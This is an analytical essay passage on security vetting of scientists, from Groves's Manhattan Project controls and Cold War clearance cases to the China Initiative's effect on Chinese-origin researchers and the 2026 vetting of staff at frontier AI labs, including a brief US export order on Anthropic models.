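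A loyalty investigation collects far more information than a polygraph, and a careful board can correct some mistakes. But when spies are rare, both methods are likely to flag mostly people who are not spies. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 200,000 people the Atomic Energy Commission had investigated by the end of 1950 were spies, and that all 20 were among the 1,600 who left or failed to get a clearance. Nearly 99% of the 1,600 would still not have been spies. Some of them may have been unsafe with secrets for other reasons, such as heavy drinking, so not all of these cases were necessarily mistakes.

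### How Groves ran wartime security

General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, employed people his security officers distrusted but tried to limit what those people could learn and whom they could tell. Qualified scientists were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk of employing someone against what that person could contribute. Groves later said that finishing the bomb was the overriding consideration.

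Groves's best-known decision concerned Oppenheimer, whom he chose to direct Los Alamos in February 1943. That June an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him or training a deputy who could take over, but preferred to tell Oppenheimer that the Army knew about his associations and to give him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash reasoned that Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his position and reputation. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay", calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

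Groves testified in 1954 that his security officers had reported they "could not and would not clear" Oppenheimer. In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he explained that he read the original interviews himself, because a security officer might not know what mattered in a technical project. Groves had cleared Oppenheimer under earlier rules, but he testified that he would not clear him on the same file under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. He interpreted the Act as allowing him to consider only whether a person might be a danger, and not the person's past service or usefulness.

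Groves also depended on scientists born abroad, including Enrico Fermi from Italy and Hans Bethe from Germany. People who had recently arrived from Axis territory often got a second, deeper background check. After that, the project relied on controls that applied to everyone. Employees got only the information they needed for their jobs, and where possible worked in small groups that could not discuss one another's work. Factories received blueprints in pieces. Los Alamos was fenced and remote, and censors read its mail. Elsewhere, security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might reveal the project.

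They also investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of which seem to have been accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In one case, they traced Southern clergymen's sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning, so a careless scientist could keep working.

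This system let Groves keep Oppenheimer. The project found no sign of German or Japanese espionage during the war, and its agents stopped some Soviet spying by following contacts between employees, party officials and Soviet consulates. They broke up the group at Berkeley in 1943 and ended another leak there in 1944. That April, the FBI uncovered a Soviet agent who had been collecting information from the project's Chicago laboratory. In these cases, investigators found political ties useful as leads, then looked for evidence of what people had done.

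The security measures missed all three spies at Los Alamos. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. Limits on information worked badly against a theorist like Fuchs. Rudolf Peierls, who recruited him in Britain, had told officials that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what the work was for. The fence did not stop him either, since he could meet his contact in Santa Fe.

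The controls also slowed the research. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that working under the policy was like doing the job "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress that the compartments had delayed the uranium bomb by eighteen months. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard was one of the Army's fiercest critics. James Franck, another physicist in Chicago, admitted in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting, but he thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

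Groves's model also gave one man great power over the scientists. In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating a petition about the use of the bomb, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Suspects did not get a hearing. The Army drafted some of the Berkeley employees and sent them to posts where it could watch them, which would have been much harder to do or justify in peacetime.

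### Repairing the peacetime system

Some scientists wanted the government to regain part of Groves's freedom to weigh a person's usefulness. On July 16, 1954, less than three weeks after the Commission ruled against Oppenheimer, the Los Alamos branch of the Federation of American Scientists gave Lewis Strauss a six-point programme and comments on Eisenhower's security order. The Federation's *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954) summarised both. The programme's first point was that national security depends on achievement as well as secrecy, so the government should exclude a talented person only for the most compelling reasons. Aftergood (2006), in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*, thought the proposals still had some relevance half a century later.

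Under the branch's other points, officials would have to state their reasons, and a person's associations could not outweigh convincing evidence of loyalty and discretion. Scientists could offer technical and moral arguments in any discussion, even unasked, and the rules would protect their right to dissent. These changes would have addressed the fear that officials might punish an adviser for unpopular advice, and much of the harm done by holding old friendships against people. But they would have done little for someone accused by an informant he could not identify. They would also have made it easier to clear another spy like Fuchs, a talented man whose colleagues thought well of him.

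Congress addressed a narrower problem in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 by requiring the Commission to match the depth of an investigation to the person's job and access. This could spare people like the geneticists who had refused to undergo a full clearance investigation for work that involved no secrets.

Scientists also commonly complained of being investigated again after they had been cleared. Lloyd Berkner, who ran the research organisation that operated Brookhaven National Laboratory, complained in 1954 that every review reopened a scientist's entire life. John Peters, a professor of medicine at Yale who advised the government on health research, won his loyalty cases in 1949 and 1952, then lost his advisory post in 1953 after the Loyalty Review Board started a third. In 1955 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had no authority to reopen a case Peters had won, but the ruling did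 not make clearances permanent.

Hidden informants were the main issue in William Greene's case, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1959. By 1954 Greene was earning $4,700 a year as an architectural draftsman, down from $18,000 as general manager of his old company. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. But the Court did not decide whether the Constitution required such disclosure in clearance cases, so the President or Congress could still try to authorise the old procedure openly.

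Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave employees of government contractors the right to written reasons, a hearing with a lawyer, and cross-examination of people who had made statements against them. Agencies could still protect some confidential informants, so the order protected employees better against a lying neighbour than against a secret source inside an intelligence operation. The Court set another limit in 1961, when it upheld a commander's decision to bar a cook from a naval weapons plant without a hearing, because the commander had authority over access to the base and the cook remained free to work elsewhere (Annenberg Classroom, *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing*).

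Better hearings would not have helped everyone. The Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness who appeared. He could not see all the FBI reports, but his supporters objected mainly to the standard the Commission applied, which cross-examination could not change. Qian's worst treatment came from the immigration authorities, and none of these reforms applied to them.

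Confronting witnesses can also be impossible when the suspect really is a spy. The best evidence against Hall was the Venona cables, which the government was determined to keep secret. If he had still held a clearance in 1950, a board required to show him its evidence would have had to expose Venona or let him keep his access.

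## What do studies of recent investigations show about scientists leaving?

In 1999, the year the Cox report revived the accusations against Qian, the government was investigating Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on nuclear weapons software at Los Alamos. Officials suspected that he had given China the design of an American warhead. The laboratory dismissed him in March, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret data, though not with passing any of it to China. He had committed a serious breach by copying a large amount of weapons data on to portable tapes. But after he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, the government dropped all but one of the charges, and the judge apologised for how it had treated him. Some Asian American academics called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories.

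Lee held a clearance, but the investigations that began in 2018 reached many scientists who had never needed one. They did open research at universities, which had been something of a refuge in Truman's time, and came under suspicion because they had federal grants and links with China. Economists know much more about the effects of these investigations than about the effects of those in the 1950s, because databases of scientific papers now let them follow many thousands of careers.

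### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said the threat now extended to universities and research institutions. The government had reason for concern, since Chinese companies and agencies had carried out a good deal of corporate espionage in the United States. But Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, note that only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the cases were against researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or income while receiving federal money.

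Prosecutors brought 77 cases, according to a count by MIT Technology Review that Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) also use in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. AsAmNews (2023) cites a figure of more than 2,000 investigations from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. On these figures, fewer than 4% of investigations led to charges. Many criminal inquiries end without charges, so the low rate does not prove that these were baseless.

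Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the Initiative. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which could not legally pay for joint work with China. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and in September the judge acquitted Hu because there was no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. By then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. The government arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later.

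Accounts differ on how the academic cases ended. Chemistry World reports that many were dismissed, while Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that most ended in acquittals or hung juries. Prosecutors won some cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the programme had found very little, if any, evidence of trade secrets reaching China. The Justice Department closed the programme on February 23, 2022, and acknowledged a perception that it had unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

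The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries. On August 20, 2018, its director, Francis Collins, wrote to American universities asking them to investigate foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cases disclosed by July 2021 involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding for a time and some lost their jobs, but criminal investigations were rare. An NIH grant often pays for a laboratory's staff and materials, so suspending it could do great damage without any court considering the evidence. A later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government action against China had had "the unintended consequences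 of creating a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

### How researchers counted the departures

The best-known figures on scientists leaving come from *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Xie, Lin and colleagues. Scientific papers normally list each author's institution, so a scientist's successive papers show where they have worked. The researchers used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million publications, to find scientists with Chinese surnames whose first papers came from American institutions. They counted a scientist as having left when later papers listed an institution abroad.

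They found 900 departures in 2010, 2,621 in 2021, and 19,955 over the whole twelve years. Life scientists were the largest group in 2021, with more than 1,000 departures, followed by scientists in mathematics and the physical sciences, with about 900.

The method counts very different moves in the same way. It records one departure when a student publishes a paper during an American doctorate and then takes a job in Shanghai, as he always intended, and one when a professor gives up a permanent post out of fear. A scientist who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the record. The dates are approximate, because a paper often comes out a year or more after its author has moved.

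The number of people who could leave was probably growing too. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that Chinese students earned about 5,800 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. In surveys from 2005 to 2015, about 87% of such graduates said they planned to stay. Departures would double if the Chinese scientific community in America doubled and the same proportion left each year.

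### What rose by 75%?

According to SCCEI's brief, departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. Chemistry World quotes less clear wording from the paper's supplement, "an accelerated departure rate (75% higher) in the last three years". That wording does not give the baseline, which greatly affects what the figure means.

The published totals rule out fairly well the most dramatic reading, that yearly departures rose by 75% between 2018 and 2021. A rise that large would mean about 1,500 people left in 2018. If departures had climbed steadily from 900 to 1,500 by 2018, and then more steeply to 2,621 in 2021, the total would be about 17,500 people, almost 2,500 fewer than the researchers counted.

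The numbers fit much better if the yearly increase in departures grew by 75%. Departures would then have risen by about 130 a year until 2018 and by about 227 a year afterwards. There would already have been about 1,940 departures in 2018, and the 2021 figure would be 35% higher than that, not 75%. On this reading, roughly 7,200 scientists left in 2019–21, about 580 more than if the earlier trend had continued.

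The 75% may instead compare the average year in 2019–21 (about 2,450 departures) with the average year in 2010–18 (about 1,400). This also fits the total, but it would not show that anything changed in 2018. If departures had grown at a constant rate of just over 10% a year, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, the average for the last three years would still be about 74% above the average for the first nine.

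The 75% figure may reflect a moderate acceleration, or mostly growth that was already under way, so it doesn't show how many people the China Initiative drove out.

### Other reasons to leave

China was trying hard to attract these scientists. Its Thousand Talents Program recruited senior academics from abroad, and a version for junior academics followed in 2013. Chinese universities could offer growing research budgets, high social standing and good pay. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* describes another Stanford study, which counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from other countries in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Much of the attraction therefore predates the Initiative.

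The destinations in *Caught in the crossfire* also suggest that pull factors mattered. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. The number who went there rose from about 430 to about 1,760, while the number who went to other countries rose from about 470 to about 865. Someone who only wanted to escape American suspicion could have gone to Canada or Singapore. But China was the easiest refuge for many because they spoke the language and had family there, so its growing share does not rule out that suspicion drove them to leave.

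The pandemic covered two of the three years after 2018 and could have increased or reduced departures. Lockdowns and anti-Asian violence gave some people a reason to leave America, but China's border closures made it harder to move there. In 2018 the State Department also shortened some visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, so some students may have left because their visas were running out rather than because they feared investigation. However, Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in refusals of Chinese student visas.

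### What scientists said they feared

The evidence that scientists were afraid is much stronger. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
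| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had them) | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome | 35% |

The respondents were university academics, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. The sample did not include those who had already left. The government was also only one source of respondents' fear. Asked why they did not feel safe, 67% cited US investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, and 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

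A separate survey in 2021 covered nearly 2,000 scientists, both Chinese and non-Chinese, at 83 large universities. Science (2021) reported that 50.7% of the Chinese scientists and 11.7% of the others feared surveillance by the US government. Only 5.7% of the Chinese scientists fully supported the FBI's investigations, compared with 22.2% of the others. A general decline in academic morale would not explain gaps this large.

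Scientists' avoidance of federal grants matters especially because federal money pays for so much American research. Of the 445 people in the 2021–22 survey who planned to avoid these grants, 84% were afraid of legal liability for mistakes on forms. The fear was reasonable, because prosecutors were bringing cases over disclosure. Honest scientists could protect themselves by not applying, since they would then have nothing to disclose. Senior academics, engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to avoid grants, while junior academics were more likely to consider moving abroad.

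There is also some evidence that behaviour changed. Applications to the National Science Foundation, another large federal funder, fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, while applications from Asian American researchers fell by 28%. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, and the figures don't show when the gap opened.

Counts of departures miss losses like that of Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist who stayed but lost most of his research program. The government arrested him in 2015, three years before the China Initiative began, and later dropped the case. Before his arrest, he was running nine federal research projects with a group of 15 people. By 2023, he had one project and one person helping him.

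### Scientists whom nobody had accused

Jia and colleagues tried to measure this kind of loss among life scientists in the United States. They identified 35,140 senior researchers who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had published with partners in other foreign countries but not China. They measured how each group's output changed after 2018. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shortage of money, should cancel out.

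The scientists with Chinese partners published only about 2% fewer papers in the main medical database than expected from the comparison group, but citations to their work fell by about 10%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inquiries. The study cannot show whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

The known NIH cases involved 214 scientists, equal to about 0.6% of the group with Chinese partners, so direct harm to them can explain only a small part of the 10% decline. The decline was also no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others. This pattern is consistent with a chilling effect, but other tensions between the two countries could also have affected scientists the NIH wasn't examining.

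The pandemic, the most obvious alternative explanation, does not seem to account for the decline very well. China's unusually strict restrictions would have disrupted work with Chinese partners more than work with partners in countries such as Germany, but the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and removing papers about Covid did not change the result. The decline was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which the pandemic would not easily explain.

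Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists about what had changed. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had their NIH funding suspended for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to equipment in China, or to the graduate students their Chinese partners used to send them. Several had moved to new research topics, which *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats as a way of adapting to the conflict. Scientists who change topics can stay, but they give up some of the experience that made them productive.

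The study's evidence on departures is weaker. Scientists with Chinese partners seemed somewhat more likely than the others to move abroad after 2018, but Jia and colleagues call this finding only suggestive. The share who left was small enough to make almost no difference to the productivity results, so most of the measured loss came from people who stayed.

### China lost some research too

Qian's departure helped China at America's expense, but the recent investigations also damaged research in China, because many scientists there depended on American partners. Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans with those who had worked closely with Europeans but not Americans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6% relative to the second's, and its papers in leading journals fell by about 9%. The declines were largest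 among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

The damage was about four times what one would expect from the Americans' share of the authors on the lost papers, which suggests that American co-authors were not easy to replace. A rough calculation in the study suggests that China would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if these partnerships had continued. The same calculation puts the loss at only 4% of all Chinese papers, and China's output was still growing fast. A similar study by Li and Wang in 2024 found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers, so the 72,000 figure should be treated with caution.

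American policymakers partly intended the decline in joint work. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, dates the peak of technical collaboration between the two countries to 2019 and presents the fall since then as a sign that protective policies are having an effect. A government may accept fewer joint papers to keep a sensitive technology from China. The security benefit is harder to see in the life sciences, where Jia and colleagues found declines across many fields, including some with little connection to national security.

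Americans also avoid Chinese partners for reasons other than fear of investigation. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which American policymakers and scientists judged research proposals that were identical except that a key partner was in either China or Germany. Both groups, including the Asian scientists, were less willing to support the proposals with a partner in China. Closing an investigation programme would not necessarily change those judgements.

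### The students who did not come

Flynn and colleagues found a larger effect on people who had not yet started an American career. They collected CVs that scientists had posted on ORCID, a public website for researchers, and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. One sample covered 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and another 50,890 graduates of American universities. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely than the comparison group to enter an American doctoral programme. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Those who came to America were 4% less likely to stay after graduating.

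Suppose, as a rough example, that 100 Chinese students would once have started American doctorates and that 87 would have stayed, as in the surveys from 2005 to 2015. With these two declines, 85 would start and about 71 would stay. America would lose 16 scientists, 13 because they never came and only three because they left after their studies. The migration figures in *Caught in the crossfire* would leave out nearly all of the 13, because they would never have published from an American institution.

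It is hard to blame the China Initiative for these changes because they began around 2016, two years before the programme started. Hostility towards China was rising in the presidential campaign at the time. The changes also affected ethnically Chinese students from third countries and people with Chinese surnames but Western first names, who were probably American. Applications and enrolments fell more in states that leaned Republican. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding to a general sense of hostility, of which investigations were one part.

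Among ethnically Chinese scientists already working in America, productivity fell by 8–11%, and they became 10% more likely to stop publishing. Some of those who stopped may have left science or joined companies. The study uses names to identify ethnicity, which is imperfect, and CVs that people choose to post on ORCID, but neither problem would easily produce a sudden change in 2016. The study is a working paper and had not been peer reviewed when it was revised in May 2025.

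A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in private American companies put more effort into their work as tensions rose. One possible reason is that some employees would lose their visas if they lost their jobs. If so, a manager could mistake anxious employees for contented ones.

### Claims of a new campaign in 2026

Some reports in 2026 describe a second campaign against Chinese scientists in American universities, but part of what they describe may never have stopped. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in 2022 and replaced it with a broader strategy against threats from several countries. Two years later, Jia and colleagues noted that funding agencies were still investigating researchers. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring back a programme like the Initiative, but it did not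 become law. A rise in new inquiries or charges would be evidence of a revival, but stories about individual cases cannot establish that there has been one.

The same caution applies to reports of an exodus. Times Higher Education describes prominent scientists leaving for China in 2026, including Chen Ye, who took a distinguished professorship at Zhejiang University after nearly two decades in the semiconductor industry. Such a post can attract scientists even if they aren't worried about investigations, and the same article notes that many Chinese researchers stay in America, including in AI.

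If investigations resumed on the scale of 2018–22, the studies give good reason to expect widespread fear, fewer joint projects with China and more scientists avoiding federal grants. They are much less useful for predicting how many scientists would leave. The surveys asked people still in America what they were considering, and the publication records show where people moved but not why. The best evidence in the migration figures that investigations drove scientists out is the extra 580 or so departures in 2019–21, but even that number depends on one reading of the 75% and includes anyone who left because of the pandemic, a visa or a better offer.

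## How are staff at frontier AI labs vetted in 2026, and how have they reacted?

Most of the scientists in the recent studies worked at universities and relied on federal grants. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, pay their own researchers and have mostly decided for themselves how closely to vet them. But in June 2026, the US government barred foreign employees of one lab, Anthropic, from using two of its newest models. The ban lasted less than three weeks and was based on citizenship, regardless of what a background check might have found.

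### Where the researchers come from

The labs do not publish their employees' nationalities, but the press has seen one list of 11 researchers, whom Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named in June 2025 as recruits to the company's new Superintelligence Lab. Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Zuckerberg had picked a few star researchers, though, so the list is a poor guide to the nationalities on an ordinary team.

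Broader estimates are based on research papers. Among researchers at American institutions with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* Three years earlier the shares were 27% and 31%. The widely quoted 38% figure comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute.

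News reports have therefore been wrong to apply the 38% to the world's top AI researchers, 47% of whom had started out in China by the same count, and to the labs' employees. The Indian Express' *AI race is a talent race, says expert, as China outpaces US* gives it as the Chinese-educated share of the world's elite researchers, while Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian report, states that almost 40% of the labs' employees are Chinese. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal analysis, applies it to people who published at NeurIPS in 2024 and at other conferences.

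That last version matches a web page headed *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, "Version 3.0", which appeared after MacroPolo had closed and said it would publish no new work on its site. The page claims that 16% of top China-educated researchers worked in China in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives 37% for that year, and Sheehan co-wrote the original tracker. The page's other figures, including its claim that 72% of these researchers now work in America, are no more reliable.

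Even the genuine figure, 38%, cannot show how many people at the labs a citizenship rule would affect. It includes professors and students, and it relies on where people took their first degree, which is only a rough sign of where they come from. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley, so this method would count him as American. Someone who studied in Beijing may also have become an American citizen since.

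Another common figure, that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated, describes an older group. It comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which identified 217 such researchers from papers published between 2010 and 2021. Fifty of them (23%) came from China. About three-quarters had held university posts while doing this research, and most were late in their careers or retired. Many of the people now training frontier models would have been too young to be included.

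In the newest count, the research centre Carnegie China analysed 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2025. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the main results. The share working in the United States had fallen from 46% in 2022 to 34%, while China's share had risen from 27% to 41%. But among those working in the United States, the proportion with first degrees from China had grown by four percentage points.

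### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes him as ordering Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees".

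Just Security describes the order a little differently, as a requirement to get a licence before releasing either model to any foreign country or foreign person. In American export law, a permanent resident is a foreign national but not a "foreign person". A Chinese engineer with a green card would therefore have lost access under the wording that RUSI quotes, but could have kept it under the usual export rule.

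Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it suspended both models for all customers. It also cut off access for its own foreign-person employees, so a researcher could lose access to a model he or she had helped build.

The government's stated concern was the models, and neither RUSI nor Just Security reports an accusation against any employee. Officials worried that adversaries might exploit a possible jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed. The company was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a "supply chain risk". RUSI thought Washington was making a public example of Anthropic. The foreign staff seem to have been caught in a quarrel between their employer and the government that had nothing to do with their own conduct.

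The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after about two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement covered only these two models. The government could still impose the same controls on another model or lab, and a foreign researcher deciding whether to take a job has to consider that possibility.

Officials had considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited by Just Security. Companies objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order on AI that the White House published ten days before the letter. If accurate, this account of private discussions would explain why the letter also alarmed people at other companies.

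### Why a colleague can count as an export

The legal basis for such a bar is the deemed-export rule. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, this counts as an export to that person's country. Aircraft makers, chip companies and universities have worked under the rule for decades. They can usually comply by limiting who may open a particular file or enter a particular workshop.

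An AI model is harder to handle in this way because it produces new information on request. Just Security argues that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology even if the model itself does not. For example, a lab may test a model before release to see whether it can help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. If it can, the tester may see controlled information. The lab may therefore have to choose testers without knowing what the answers will contain.

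The June letter went further by controlling the models themselves. Under the ordinary rule, most foreign employees could use a model for harmless work, and the lab had to worry about only a few tasks. Under the letter, foreign employees could not use the model even to correct an email.

### The government's offer to help

A week before the letter, the government had taken a friendlier approach. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), President Trump told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". A lab can check an applicant's degree and past employers, but it cannot search intelligence files for ties to a foreign spy agency.

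State law also limits how a company can vet people on its own. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He said these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

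Under NSPM-11, the government might keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but an employee might then lose access because of a report they could not see, as William Greene did in the 1950s. Eisenhower's 1960 reforms covered access to classified information. A lab's unreleased model may not be classified, so employees would need another way to challenge a mistake.

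### Why the labs are under pressure

The labs face a risk of espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit China. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, they alleged that a Beijing company had been secretly paying him. Ding was convicted of taking valuable technology, whereas most of the academics in the China Initiative cases were accused of leaving information off forms.

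A second case, at OpenAI, is still unproven. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleged that he had searched internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. According to Mint, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recordings. They had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. If the allegations are true, a security programme that concentrated on Chinese employees would probably have missed him.

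Outside experts also think the labs' defences are weak. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, summarises a Financial Times report that placed both companies at or below the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. The levels measure how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The third level should stop ordinary criminals, but probably not a determined foreign government. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and it did not believe any other leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

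Some of these weaknesses have little to do with whom a lab hires. Reuters found that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could read details of many projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI replied that it held the model weights and much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. Dividing up the rest would limit what a spy of any nationality, or a hacker with a stolen password, could take. General Groves used the same method on the Manhattan Project, where scientists complained that it slowed their work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the labs, likewise expects that limiting employees' access and isolating computer systems could slow model development.

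### What staff encounter now

The labs have described their vetting only in general terms. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The company has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Before listing its shares, it warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states might put pressure on employees after they joined. A background check at hiring would not detect pressure that begins later, which is one reason to keep monitoring staff.

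Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, gave a very different account, arguing that the labs do little security vetting. He called for mandatory background checks and perhaps tighter rules on hiring foreigners. He also estimated a 90% chance that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. That figure is his opinion, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon and Anthropic could both be partly right about vetting, since a company may check a few sensitive posts closely and most others lightly.

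Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring more people for counterintelligence. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. By mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for these jobs in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

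Security measures have changed employees' daily routine. OpenAI's training includes a story about a stranger at a playground who brings a child, makes friends with an employee and turns out to be a spy. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These rules are a nuisance, but they apply to all employees regardless of where they were born.

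### Matching the check to the job

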